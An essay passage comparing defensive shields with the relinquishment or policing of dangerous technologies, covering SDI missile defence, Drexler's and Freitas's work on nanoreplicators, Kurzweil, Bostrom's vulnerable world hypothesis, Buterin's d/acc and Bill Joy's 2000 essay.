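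Bethe and his colleagues disputed the fourth premise because an attacker can build more warheads. The United States had itself responded this way when the Soviet Union began to install a rudimentary defence. American engineers developed missiles with several warheads each, and the government deployed them even after the ABM Treaty had removed the reason for them. Hoffman accepted part of this objection, since he required a defence to compare favourably in cost with additions to the Soviet force.

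### Accidents, small attacks and saving lives

A partial shield might also stop a missile launched by mistake, or a handful fired by a small state. In December 1986 a panel of the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank, proposed ground-based interceptors partly for this purpose. The panel included Jastrow. According to AIP's *SDI*, a news report in Physics Today, it expected more than 90 per cent protection by 1994 against 10,000 warheads and 100,000 decoys. Up to a thousand warheads could still get through, so the proposal made more sense against a few missiles than against a full attack.

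Garwin thought there were quicker and cheaper remedies. Missiles on American test ranges carried a device that destroyed them when it received a secret radio code, and both countries could fit one to their operational missiles within a year. This would deal with accidental launches, as long as the country that made the mistake sent the code. He suggested stopping a single missile from a state such as Libya with existing warning satellites and a few Minuteman missiles, which would intercept the warhead with a nuclear explosion in space. Bethe's group added that terrorists would be more likely to bring a bomb in by ship or plane.

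A partial shield could still save lives if deterrence failed. The physicist Arthur Broyles made this argument in AIP's *Making nuclear war obsolete*, a set of 1986 letters to Physics Today. He expected some government to make a mistake sooner or later, and thought any defence would then be welcome, including shelters and evacuation. The argument is hard to dispute if the size of the attack is fixed. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the size was not fixed, and warned that a defence could lead to more deaths than having none.

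In the same letters, Alvin Weinberg and Jack Barkenbus proposed to prevent such a build-up by having each country scrap missiles as it deployed interceptors, in an agreed ratio. They lived in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, probably a Soviet target, and preferred to face fewer missiles, even with interceptors to protect them. Garwin replied that the plan could work for defences that clearly protected only silos. He thought it would fail for weapons designed to hit missiles in their boost phase, which had more in common with an attack on silos.

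### How the aim shifted

The official aim changed early, though the original goal survived in public. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* criticises the 1984 presidential directive authorising SDI for diluting Reagan's goal to "enhancing deterrence". As late as December 1984, according to Bethe and his colleagues, Reagan and his defence secretary insisted that SDI would not be devoted merely to defending silos. Yonas (1985), in *Strategic Defense Initiative*, presented the programme to physicists as research into protecting populations, but he recalls in his memoir that he advocated a defence to strengthen deterrence, "not protection of population".

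By 1986 Teller and several members of Congress were calling for fairly simple, mostly ground-based defences to be deployed by the end of the decade, because they doubted that political support would last through ten more years of research. Robinson opposed defending only missile fields because he feared that the Soviet Union could easily overwhelm such a defence and that leaving out the population "would undercut support for the program".

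Critics objected that the justification for SDI had changed. The public supported the programme because it promised to protect people, but the technical case increasingly rested on other aims. Garwin recalled that in 1983 White House staff had called people who defended retaliation "bloodthirsty". By 1986, he argued, those working on SDI had themselves rejected a perfect defence as infeasible and were justifying the programme partly as a way to strengthen retaliation. Bethe's group called the new justifications "ersatz rationales".

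Advocates could reasonably answer that Hoffman had openly recommended partial systems in October 1983, before the SDI office existed, as insurance in case the full shield proved impossible. Partial systems could also serve as the full shield's lower layers and give their operators experience. But the moral argument for a full shield does not apply to a partial one. Defending missile silos preserves the threat to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, which Reagan wanted to escape.

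### SDI and the Soviet Union

SDI's supporters also argue that the program was useful whether or not the shield could work. They say that fear of American technology brought Soviet leaders to negotiate, and that trying to keep up helped to ruin the Soviet economy.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Yonas quotes advice given to Mikhail Gorbachev before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 that American defences might eventually be 99 per cent effective and that Soviet research was four to five years behind. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recalled that the Soviet offer of nuclear disarmament by 2000 was partly a plan "to crush SDI". The foreign policy analysts Michael Mandelbaum and Strobe Talbott, whom AIP quotes, thought SDI had played an important part in making Soviet leaders rethink their security. But SDI was also an obstacle to agreement. The Reykjavik summit ended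 without a deal after Gorbachev demanded that testing stay in the laboratory and Reagan refused.

The claim about the economy is weaker. Yonas himself describes large Soviet laser projects that began well before 1983, so SDI cannot have caused all of that spending. Garwin cited CIA testimony that the Soviet Union spent about $30 billion a year on strategic defence, of which only about $1 billion went to technology like SDI's. Soviet officials planned to defeat the shield with decoys, space mines and faster-burning missiles. Roald Sagdeyev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, thought such countermeasures would cost far less than the American defence.

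### The return of the national shield

After leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, the United States built only a limited defence against small states and accidental or unauthorised launches. President Donald Trump broadened that aim in an executive order of 27 January 2025, which began the programme now called Golden Dome. The order describes attack by ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles as the most catastrophic threat facing the country, and sets a policy of defending citizens and critical infrastructure against any foreign attack from the air. It therefore covers weapons that SDI left out. In May 2025, Trump said that the shield would finish the job Reagan had started and would stop close to 100 per cent of missiles.

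The same order also commits the government to guaranteeing that American nuclear forces can strike back after an attack. It combines the aim of a complete shield, to protect the population, with the aim of a partial shield, to secure the ability to retaliate. It keeps the threat of retaliation that Reagan had hoped to make unnecessary.

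## The case for shields against self-replicating machines, pathogens and AI

Ballistic missiles are large and difficult to build, so governments can limit them by treaty even if nobody can shoot them all down. Some writers doubt that treaties will work for technologies that copy themselves. They argue that if a dangerous machine or organism is microscopic and comes out of ordinary research, no ban will stop everyone from making it, so the defences must come first. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this argument at length in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which introduced the word "nanotechnology" to the public.

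### Why Drexler expected bans to fail

Drexler described assemblers, hypothetical machines smaller than a living cell that would build objects by joining molecules in a chosen order. An assembler that can build almost anything could also copy itself, so a handful could quickly become trillions. Manufacturing would become very cheap, but an accident or attack would be hard to contain. Drexler wrote that artificial "bacteria" that were tougher than real ones and could eat nearly anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists call this the grey goo problem.

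Drexler argued that if some researchers refuse to develop replicators, others will carry on, and that a ban in one country or alliance would only give the lead to a state outside it, perhaps a more repressive one. He thought giving up replicators alone would be worse than giving up nuclear weapons, because a state could use replicators to occupy territory and govern people, which nuclear weapons cannot do, or to exterminate a population that resisted.

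He found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but saw two obstacles. The first was that negotiators would have no obvious place to draw the line. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as computing leads to artificial intelligence, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits. A nuclear treaty can define what it forbids because nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals. The second obstacle was inspection. Inspectors can find reactors and weapons factories, but they would have little hope of finding microscopic machines or a program on somebody's computer. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries with nuclear weapons and then watching the whole world indefinitely.

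Another of Drexler's arguments weakens the point about inspection. He doubted that the democracies could reach a major breakthrough in secret, because it would take too many people too many years. The same would be true of anyone else who tried to build the first assembler, so inspectors might have a fair chance of noticing. A ban would become much harder to enforce once assemblers existed and the knowledge had spread. Drexler wanted opponents of the technology to press for selective delays, to postpone particular threats until defences were ready.

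### What an active shield would do

Sealed laboratories could contain early experiments, but Drexler thought that no fixed barrier would stop organised groups intent on harm. He proposed active shields, made up of tiny machines that would patrol the environment much as white blood cells patrol the body, automatically seeking out and destroying dangerous replicators of every kind.

Nobody could yet describe the threats in detail, so he proposed discovering them through competition. Engineers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would build threats and shields and test them against each other inside sealed laboratories. The best shields would then go through trials in Earthlike environments in space.

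Drexler was confident that such a shield was possible partly because of biology. Cells use molecular machines to fight viruses, and bodies use cells to fight bacteria. After a billion years of this arms race, defences still work often enough for life to continue. He attributed their success to the general advantages of a defender, which is already established, fights on familiar ground, and can draw on the whole body's resources against a few invaders.

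Drexler also expected the country or alliance that first built assemblers to gain an overwhelming lead and stop rivals from catching up. An active shield would then face only what attackers could assemble in secret inside the territory it protected, so its task would be closer to policing than to war. Automated engineering systems could do a million years' worth of human design work in one year. This might be enough for defenders to explore what physics allows and prepare for all of it before seeing any particular weapon. Since institutions can restrain other institutions, Drexler thought AI systems could probably control other AI systems.

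Biology supports the case for shields less than Drexler suggested. A species can survive even when immune systems fail in millions of individuals, but a replicator that consumed the biosphere would leave no survivors. Drexler admitted that failures have been common in nature. The technical argument also assumes that people can already trust an AI capable of a million years' worth of engineering, although controlling such systems is one of the problems shields are supposed to solve.

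The main difficulty is timing, because a shield made of assemblers cannot exist before assemblers do. The novelist John Robert Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, called Drexler's idea "seemingly suicidal" and proposed filling the air, oceans and ground with defensive machines that would constantly signal to their neighbours that all was well. An interruption in the signals would trigger a counterattack. Marlow conceded that this swarm could not be in place before the threat either. Drexler hoped to gain time by keeping the first assemblers secret, limiting what they could do and working in sealed laboratories. His plan works only if whoever builds assemblers first stays ahead long enough to build the shield. Critics such as Joy also feared that a shield might attack the life it was meant to protect.

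Drexler did not treat the Strategic Defense Initiative as a model. He objected that almost any weapon able to destroy missiles from orbit could also destroy an opponent's defences or keep the opponent out of space. He suggested an automatic system that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whoever had launched them. No general would have day-to-day command of it, and other countries would inspect its designs and components. Space would then be an obstacle to both sides, as mountain ranges were in earlier wars.

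This proposal addresses the fear that a shield would help its owner strike first. It does less to stop missiles, because decoys would still confuse the sensors and an attacker could launch in groups too small to trigger the system. Drexler was unsure whether it would be practical before assemblers existed, and he accepted that banning space weapons might be the best way to reduce the near-term danger.

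### Waste heat as a warning

In the spring of 2000, shortly after Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), concluded that fast replicators would give off enough heat for defenders to detect them in time to act.

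He estimated that the simplest suitable machine would contain about 70 million atoms and take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slows the growth, the total mass M after a time t is

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the replication time. One machine weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and the carbon in living things could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of them. Growth by that factor takes about 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds. On these assumptions the biosphere would last a little over two hours.

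Several things would slow the process. Replicators carried by the wind from one place would need almost a month to cover the Earth, although an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to about 40 minutes. Some designs need far more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. But Freitas found waste heat more restrictive. He assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can radiate only a certain amount of heat at a given temperature, and sunlight already accounts for most of it. If E is the energy released during the last doubling of the replicators, that doubling takes at least

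t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S),

where R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, S is the heat it receives from the Sun, σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Replicators that work faster must raise T. If they warm the Earth by only about 4°C, the last doubling takes about 20 months.

Once heat limits replication, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because there is twice as much to build. All the heat-limited doublings together therefore take about twice as long as the final one. At an average surface temperature of 27°C, the limit takes effect when replicators equal only 0.001 per cent of the biosphere's mass, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Freitas gave a total of 20 months for the 4°C case, but by this rule it would be more than three years.

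Replicators that grew slowly enough to stay cool would need many years, and new plant growth would replace some of what they ate. Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance from satellites to look for unexplained hot spots and, later, sampling of land, sea and air. He also wanted a long research programme on countermeasures and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators able to forage for themselves.

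The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the numbers but thought the conclusion too optimistic. The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Plants already manage with 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought 0.1 might be possible in theory. Freitas's own calculations give these minimum times for the last doubling:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
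|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules, the warning time falls from seven months to about three weeks. Freitas defended the higher figure, arguing that early machines would be inefficient, particularly if they had to digest many kinds of living matter. He may be right about the first replicators, but their inefficiency gives no lasting protection.

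Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected that even inefficient machines could kill the biosphere without converting all of it. Replicators might turn a tenth of the living matter into copies and shred or store the rest. McCluskey estimated that destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as the heat calculation implies. The relevant limit would be the energy needed to kill, which Freitas had not calculated for the biosphere as a whole.

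Both critics also thought Freitas had treated detection as most of the problem. McCluskey gave AIDS, wildfires and invasions as cases where early detection had not been enough. Freitas did discuss how to respond, and argued that defenders would have three advantages. They could stockpile large numbers of defensive machines in advance. Those machines could concentrate on fighting, while the attackers also had to copy themselves. Finally, disabling a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. He recognised that defenders would lose the last two advantages once the attackers finished multiplying and turned to destruction.

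Early action would therefore be very important. Freitas calculated that about 40 grams of hostile machines could kill a person in one second, but a milligram would need about sixty years. He imagined defensive machines catching infestations this small by entering every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ such cells, and inspecting each would take 100 seconds, so this would require about 10²¹ machines. Together they would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts.

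Finney replied that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that Freitas had given it to the defenders while assuming that the attackers could not match the efficiency of a green plant. He argued that a fair comparison would give both sides similar technology, or explain how the defenders had gained their lead.

Freitas's analysis of airborne replicators shows how short the warning could be. Replicators that used sunlight and carbon dioxide to multiply might block 1 per cent of the Sun's light after 1.85 days, when instruments could detect them, and nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. He proposed that defensive machines clear the air by carrying up a worldwide net of fibres a nanometre thick from a million sites. One sweep would take about 24 hours. The replicators' growth would slow sharply once they shaded one another, so the defensive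 machines could still catch up, but the sky would go dark before they finished. Better sensors might detect the replicators much sooner.

### The 2004 revision

By 2004 Drexler thought the chief danger was what people might deliberately do with powerful technology, and he called grey goo, the scenario of runaway replicators, "an obsolete distraction". *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarised a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher. They argued that factories the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts fixed in place, would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of free-living machines, so nobody would have a good commercial reason to develop a replicator that could survive outdoors.

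An accident seems much less likely on this view. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which lists five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny package: moving through the environment, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own instructions, digesting random chemicals and building copies of itself. A fabricator removed from a desktop factory would stop working. The center thought that goo had almost no military or commercial value, but that a blackmailer or an irresponsible hobbyist might still want it. Phoenix and Drexler said that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

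The revision weakens part of the case for active shields. Drexler had designed them mainly against things that multiply, which Freitas hoped to detect by the heat and rising numbers that growth produces. A factory could produce weapons that never copy themselves and show neither sign until someone uses them. Drexler now expected such weapons to be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract investment. He recommended considering them in the context of military competition and arms control, the approach he had thought inadequate for nanotechnology in 1986.

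Freitas and Merkle still rejected a general halt to research. They argued that it would not stop everyone and would slow responsible groups first, leaving the world without countermeasures when a weapon appeared. They noted that even Joy had said in 2003 that the technologies would not stop themselves and that people should try to give "the good guys a head start". They compared future defences to firefighting, which ranges from a kitchen extinguisher to fleets of aircraft. The comparison works for accidents that stay local long enough for help to arrive. It works less well for deliberate attacks, because fuel and weather limit fires, while someone who designs a replicator can study the defences first.

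### Kurzweil and the computer virus

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to prompt Joy's essay, replied to it in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He pointed out that people already live with an artificial replicator, the computer virus. When these viruses first appeared, some experts feared they would eventually destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers responded with what Kurzweil called a technological immune system, which includes software that recognises malicious code and updates that close the gaps it uses. Viruses still cause damage, but far less than the benefit people get from computers.

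Kurzweil expected the same response to work for engineered pathogens and nanomachines. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this strengthened his case. He reasoned that because the harm is small, more people are willing to release viruses and society makes only a moderate effort to stop them. Fewer people would be willing to release a lethal replicator, and society would respond far more seriously. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes an article for the magazine CIO in which he described developing defences as a race to which "there is no alternative".

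The analogy does show that a defence can adapt to a long series of new replicators without knowing all of them in advance. But computing can tolerate some leakage because the damage can largely be repaired. Antivirus companies have often learned to recognise a virus from the first machines it infected. The machines' owners lose time and data but can wipe them and restore a backup, and the company can send the remedy to everyone else over the network. A pathogen can kill the first people it infects, and a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected, which takes much longer than sending a file.

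Kurzweil's claim about motives is uncertain too. Freitas and Merkle cite the journalist Clive Thompson, who in 2004 visited an Austrian programmer who had published a tool for making malicious programs. Users only had to answer a few questions, including whether to erase the hard drive. Thompson found that skilled authors often published their code without releasing it, and that less skilled people then spread it. If biology or nanotechnology developed in the same way, people could release weapons they were unable to design, and a few people with murderous intentions might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Some virus writers also emailed their programs to antivirus companies so that a defence was ready before anyone released them, but someone planning mass murder would be very unlikely to do the same.

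People would plausibly respond more strongly to lethal threats, but effort does not guarantee success. Governments took nuclear missiles extremely seriously and still could not reliably defend their cities against a large attack. Kurzweil needed to show that defenders could find and stop a new replicator before it did irreversible harm, and he could not show this from the history of computer viruses.

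### Developing defences first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea behind Drexler's shields against particular machines into a general rule, called differential technological development. Under this rule, people should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies. In a later defence of the rule, quoted in Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Bostrom argued that the order of development matters even if people will eventually develop every possible technology. For example, the world is safer if amateurs become able to make new viruses only after people have learned to make new vaccines in weeks.

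Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, notes that whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can produce antibodies against it. Preparing defences early can therefore turn a potential catastrophe into a smaller problem, even if the threat itself doesn't change.

Bostrom advised researchers to avoid work on bioweapons and laser isotope separation, a method that could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. He also advised them to think twice before speeding up machines that synthesise DNA, and to support better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programmes. He acknowledged that applying the rule well would be difficult.

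A serious objection is that people may not recognise a dangerous technology until they know enough to use it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally smothers one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. To prepare for such a fire, the inhabitants would have to learn the chemistry, and they would then know how to start one. If real technologies hold similar surprises, research on defence could reveal new weapons. The rule works best for dangers that people already understand, such as known families of viruses.

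In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism*. He judged a technology by whether it mainly helps people attack others, meaning act against their interests in ways they feel they must respond to, or mainly helps people protect themselves. He particularly favoured defences that work without a large central authority, whereas Drexler's shield depended on one dominant power.

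Buterin divided defence into four kinds:

- Macro physical defence covers conventional protection and infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis.
- Micro physical defence deals with disease and, later, nanotechnology. Examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines.
- Cyber defence protects computers and data in cases where reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is.
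- Information defence helps people to judge claims when they may disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin's examples included Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add corrections to posts.

The test is hard to apply to technologies with many uses. A machine that makes DNA can help produce a vaccine or a pathogen, and an AI system that finds software flaws can help someone repair or exploit them. The same tool may favour defenders if a hospital or company installs repairs quickly, and attackers if it does not. Advocates can answer that they need only shift the overall balance, and some projects are easy to classify, such as air filters, which have little use as weapons. But general-purpose AI, the technology that worried Buterin most, is not clearly defensive or offensive.

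Markets also tend to provide too little defence, because someone who helps to stop an epidemic, for example, protects many people who never pay for it. Nielsen writes that Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved. He suggests taxing AI companies for harm they cause to others, as a carbon tax charges polluters, but notes that the tax would have to account for the wide benefits their models may also bring.

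In a January 2025 update, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin considered what to do if very powerful AI arrived before the defences. He first proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for damage. If stronger measures were needed, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Large AI computers would contain a chip that shut them down unless three international bodies sent approval every week. This fallback requires the kind of worldwide, verifiable restriction that Drexler had thought almost impossible. However, it would be temporary and would apply to large data centres, which are much easier to find than microscopic machines.

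## The case for giving up or policing dangerous technologies instead

Developing defences first works only if they are ready in time. Some writers doubt that they will be, and would rather keep the dangerous technology from existing or stop people from misusing it. In his 2000 essay, Bill Joy recommended giving up the most dangerous research, an approach he called relinquishment. Nick Bostrom later argued that relinquishment would not work as a general way to protect the world, and that the world might need far stronger policing and global governance.

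### Joy's argument

Joy argued in four steps:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can produce things that copy themselves. They will not require rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous damage.
2. These technologies are too powerful for anyone to build shields against them "in the time frame of interest".
3. Even if shields were possible, the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.
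4. Shields are therefore undesirable, unachievable or both, so people should limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

The conclusion also depends on relinquishment being achievable and less harmful than shields. Joy wrote much less about this assumption than about the dangers.

The only real shield Joy discussed was SDI, and missile defence does not support his claim about self-replication. He pointed out himself that a bomb explodes only once, while one self-copying robot can become many.

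This difference means that a leaky shield can succeed against a disease, although a small shortfall can be disastrous. If a defence stops 70 per cent of 1,000 warheads, 300 get through. But if each person with a disease would infect three others, a defence that prevents 70 per cent of those infections reduces the average to 0.9, so the outbreak shrinks and dies out. If the defence prevents only 60 per cent, each patient infects 1.2 people on average and the outbreak keeps growing.

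The missile case better supports Joy's claim about time. SDI's scientists expected decades of research, and the United States still has no shield against a large attack. But Soviet missiles already existed when that research began, whereas Joy was mostly worried about weapons that nobody had made. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2020, so defenders against nanotechnology had more time than he expected.

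Joy based his claim about side effects on his fear of Drexler's active shield and gave no examples from genetic engineering or robotics. The claim seems wrong for simple defences, since an air filter is less dangerous than a plague.

Joy also wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied". This makes the technologies more dangerous, but also harder to relinquish, because one laboratory's restraint achieves little if another publishes the result. Joy proposed acting before the knowledge spreads, which would mean giving up some research before knowing what good or harm it would do.

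### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969 without waiting for other countries. Joy explained that these weapons took great effort to create but hostile states or terrorists could easily copy them afterwards, so the United States was safer if it did not do the pioneering work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined.

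The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which Joy's essay does not mention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox under the pretence of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

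The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure the other was complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet program shows that a large country can break an unverified ban for nearly twenty years.

The history of biological weapons still supports part of Joy's argument. The United States gave them up without any obvious loss of security, although it kept nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also stopped producing new designs for others to copy. But Joy wanted to limit knowledge as well as weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention is not a precedent for that, because it bans weapons but allows research on protection against disease.

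Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for his three technologies than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that instruments can measure, and governments could keep military research in national laboratories. Companies were developing the newer technologies for sale, and the same work could have civilian and military uses. He proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt an oath like the one doctors take and to report colleagues who broke it.

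### Replies to Joy, and his later position

In the same reply in which he compared future defences to antivirus software, Ray Kurzweil accepted a narrow form of relinquishment. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation founded by Drexler, against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He rejected giving up whole fields because he thought it would sacrifice cures for disease, require a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would become the experts.

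Joy and Kurzweil were closer than this suggests. Joy also saw benefits in genetic engineering and wanted to give up only what was too dangerous, though the two disagreed about how much that included. Kurzweil's warning about underground research is strongest for work that a few people can do with ordinary equipment. It is weaker for a program like Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and needed the protection of a state.

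John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid objected that Joy had predicted the course of technology without taking society into account. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they noted that genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable until public opposition forced companies to retreat. They compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, who had predicted that population growth would lead to famine, and argued that such warnings can help bring about the changes that prove them wrong.

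This is a good answer to fatalism but a weaker objection to relinquishment, since a public that rejects a technology is relinquishing it. Societies also tend to respond after seeing some harm. If the first accident could be irreversible, they would have to respond to a warning alone.

By 2003 Joy was less sure what to do. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he stood by everything in the essay. He had since written two book manuscripts but was holding back the second, which was about solutions, because the solutions did not satisfy him. He complained that markets ignore catastrophic risks because investors "don't have to pay the bill".

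Joy still wanted scientists to police themselves, with international organisations promoting ethical standards. He rejected centralised surveillance such as Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for terrorists. He thought people might have to give up some powerful technology to keep their civil liberties. But when Reiss asked what would make scientists accept limits, he answered "Catastrophe," and limits accepted only after a catastrophe would come too late for the dangers that worried him most.

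### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

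- Governments cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

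He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, instead finds that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could close every physics department, but some of the excluded students would work out the reason. It could not confiscate all the glass and batteries. Before long some people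 would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity. In Bostrom's optimistic version, survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance.

Nielsen adds in his 2023 notes that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. He also argues that such an easy catastrophe could be possible even though none has happened by accident, because natural processes have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones.

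#### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Among gentler remedies, Bostrom supports avoiding particular lines of research but thinks stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Developing defences first can gain time, but it does not solve the problem if attackers keep their advantage however far technology advances. In his scheme, a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable, so his argument, like Joy's, depends on shields failing or arriving too late.

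He also considers reducing the number of people who want mass destruction, and finds that this would help surprisingly little. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a population of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. Nobody knows how many of them a new technology would need in order to devastate civilisation. If it is as likely to need between one and ten as between ten and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, the risk is proportional to the logarithm of the size of the group. Halving the group to 4,000 then cuts the risk by only

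1 − log(4,000) / log(8,000) ≈ 8 per cent.

Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10 per cent.

He concludes that a general solution would require two new capacities. The first is policing that can stop almost anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. His example is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

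The second is global governance strong enough to make every country cooperate. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Governments can also be the attackers. If a technology made a nuclear first strike safe, it would tempt governments to launch one, and better policing at home would not stop them.

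Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until a black ball appeared. Negotiating a treaty or building a surveillance system takes years, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He suggests that governments could build the surveillance in advance and leave most of it switched off.

#### Objections from liberty and the abuse of power

Bostrom lists dangers in his own proposals. Surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused system would create a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, but he does not say whether the benefits ultimately outweigh the dangers.

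False alarms would be another problem. If the Panopticon wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would accuse eight million of them, or a thousand for each of the 8,000 real suspects. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

Policing, like a shield, would let some attacks through. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of 8,000 attackers, eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a pathogen, each of which could kill billions. Preventive policing therefore has to be nearly perfect in the same cases as a shield.

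Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy. In the 2023 notes, Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats while protecting freedom and privacy. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, so Nielsen thinks they could be much better.

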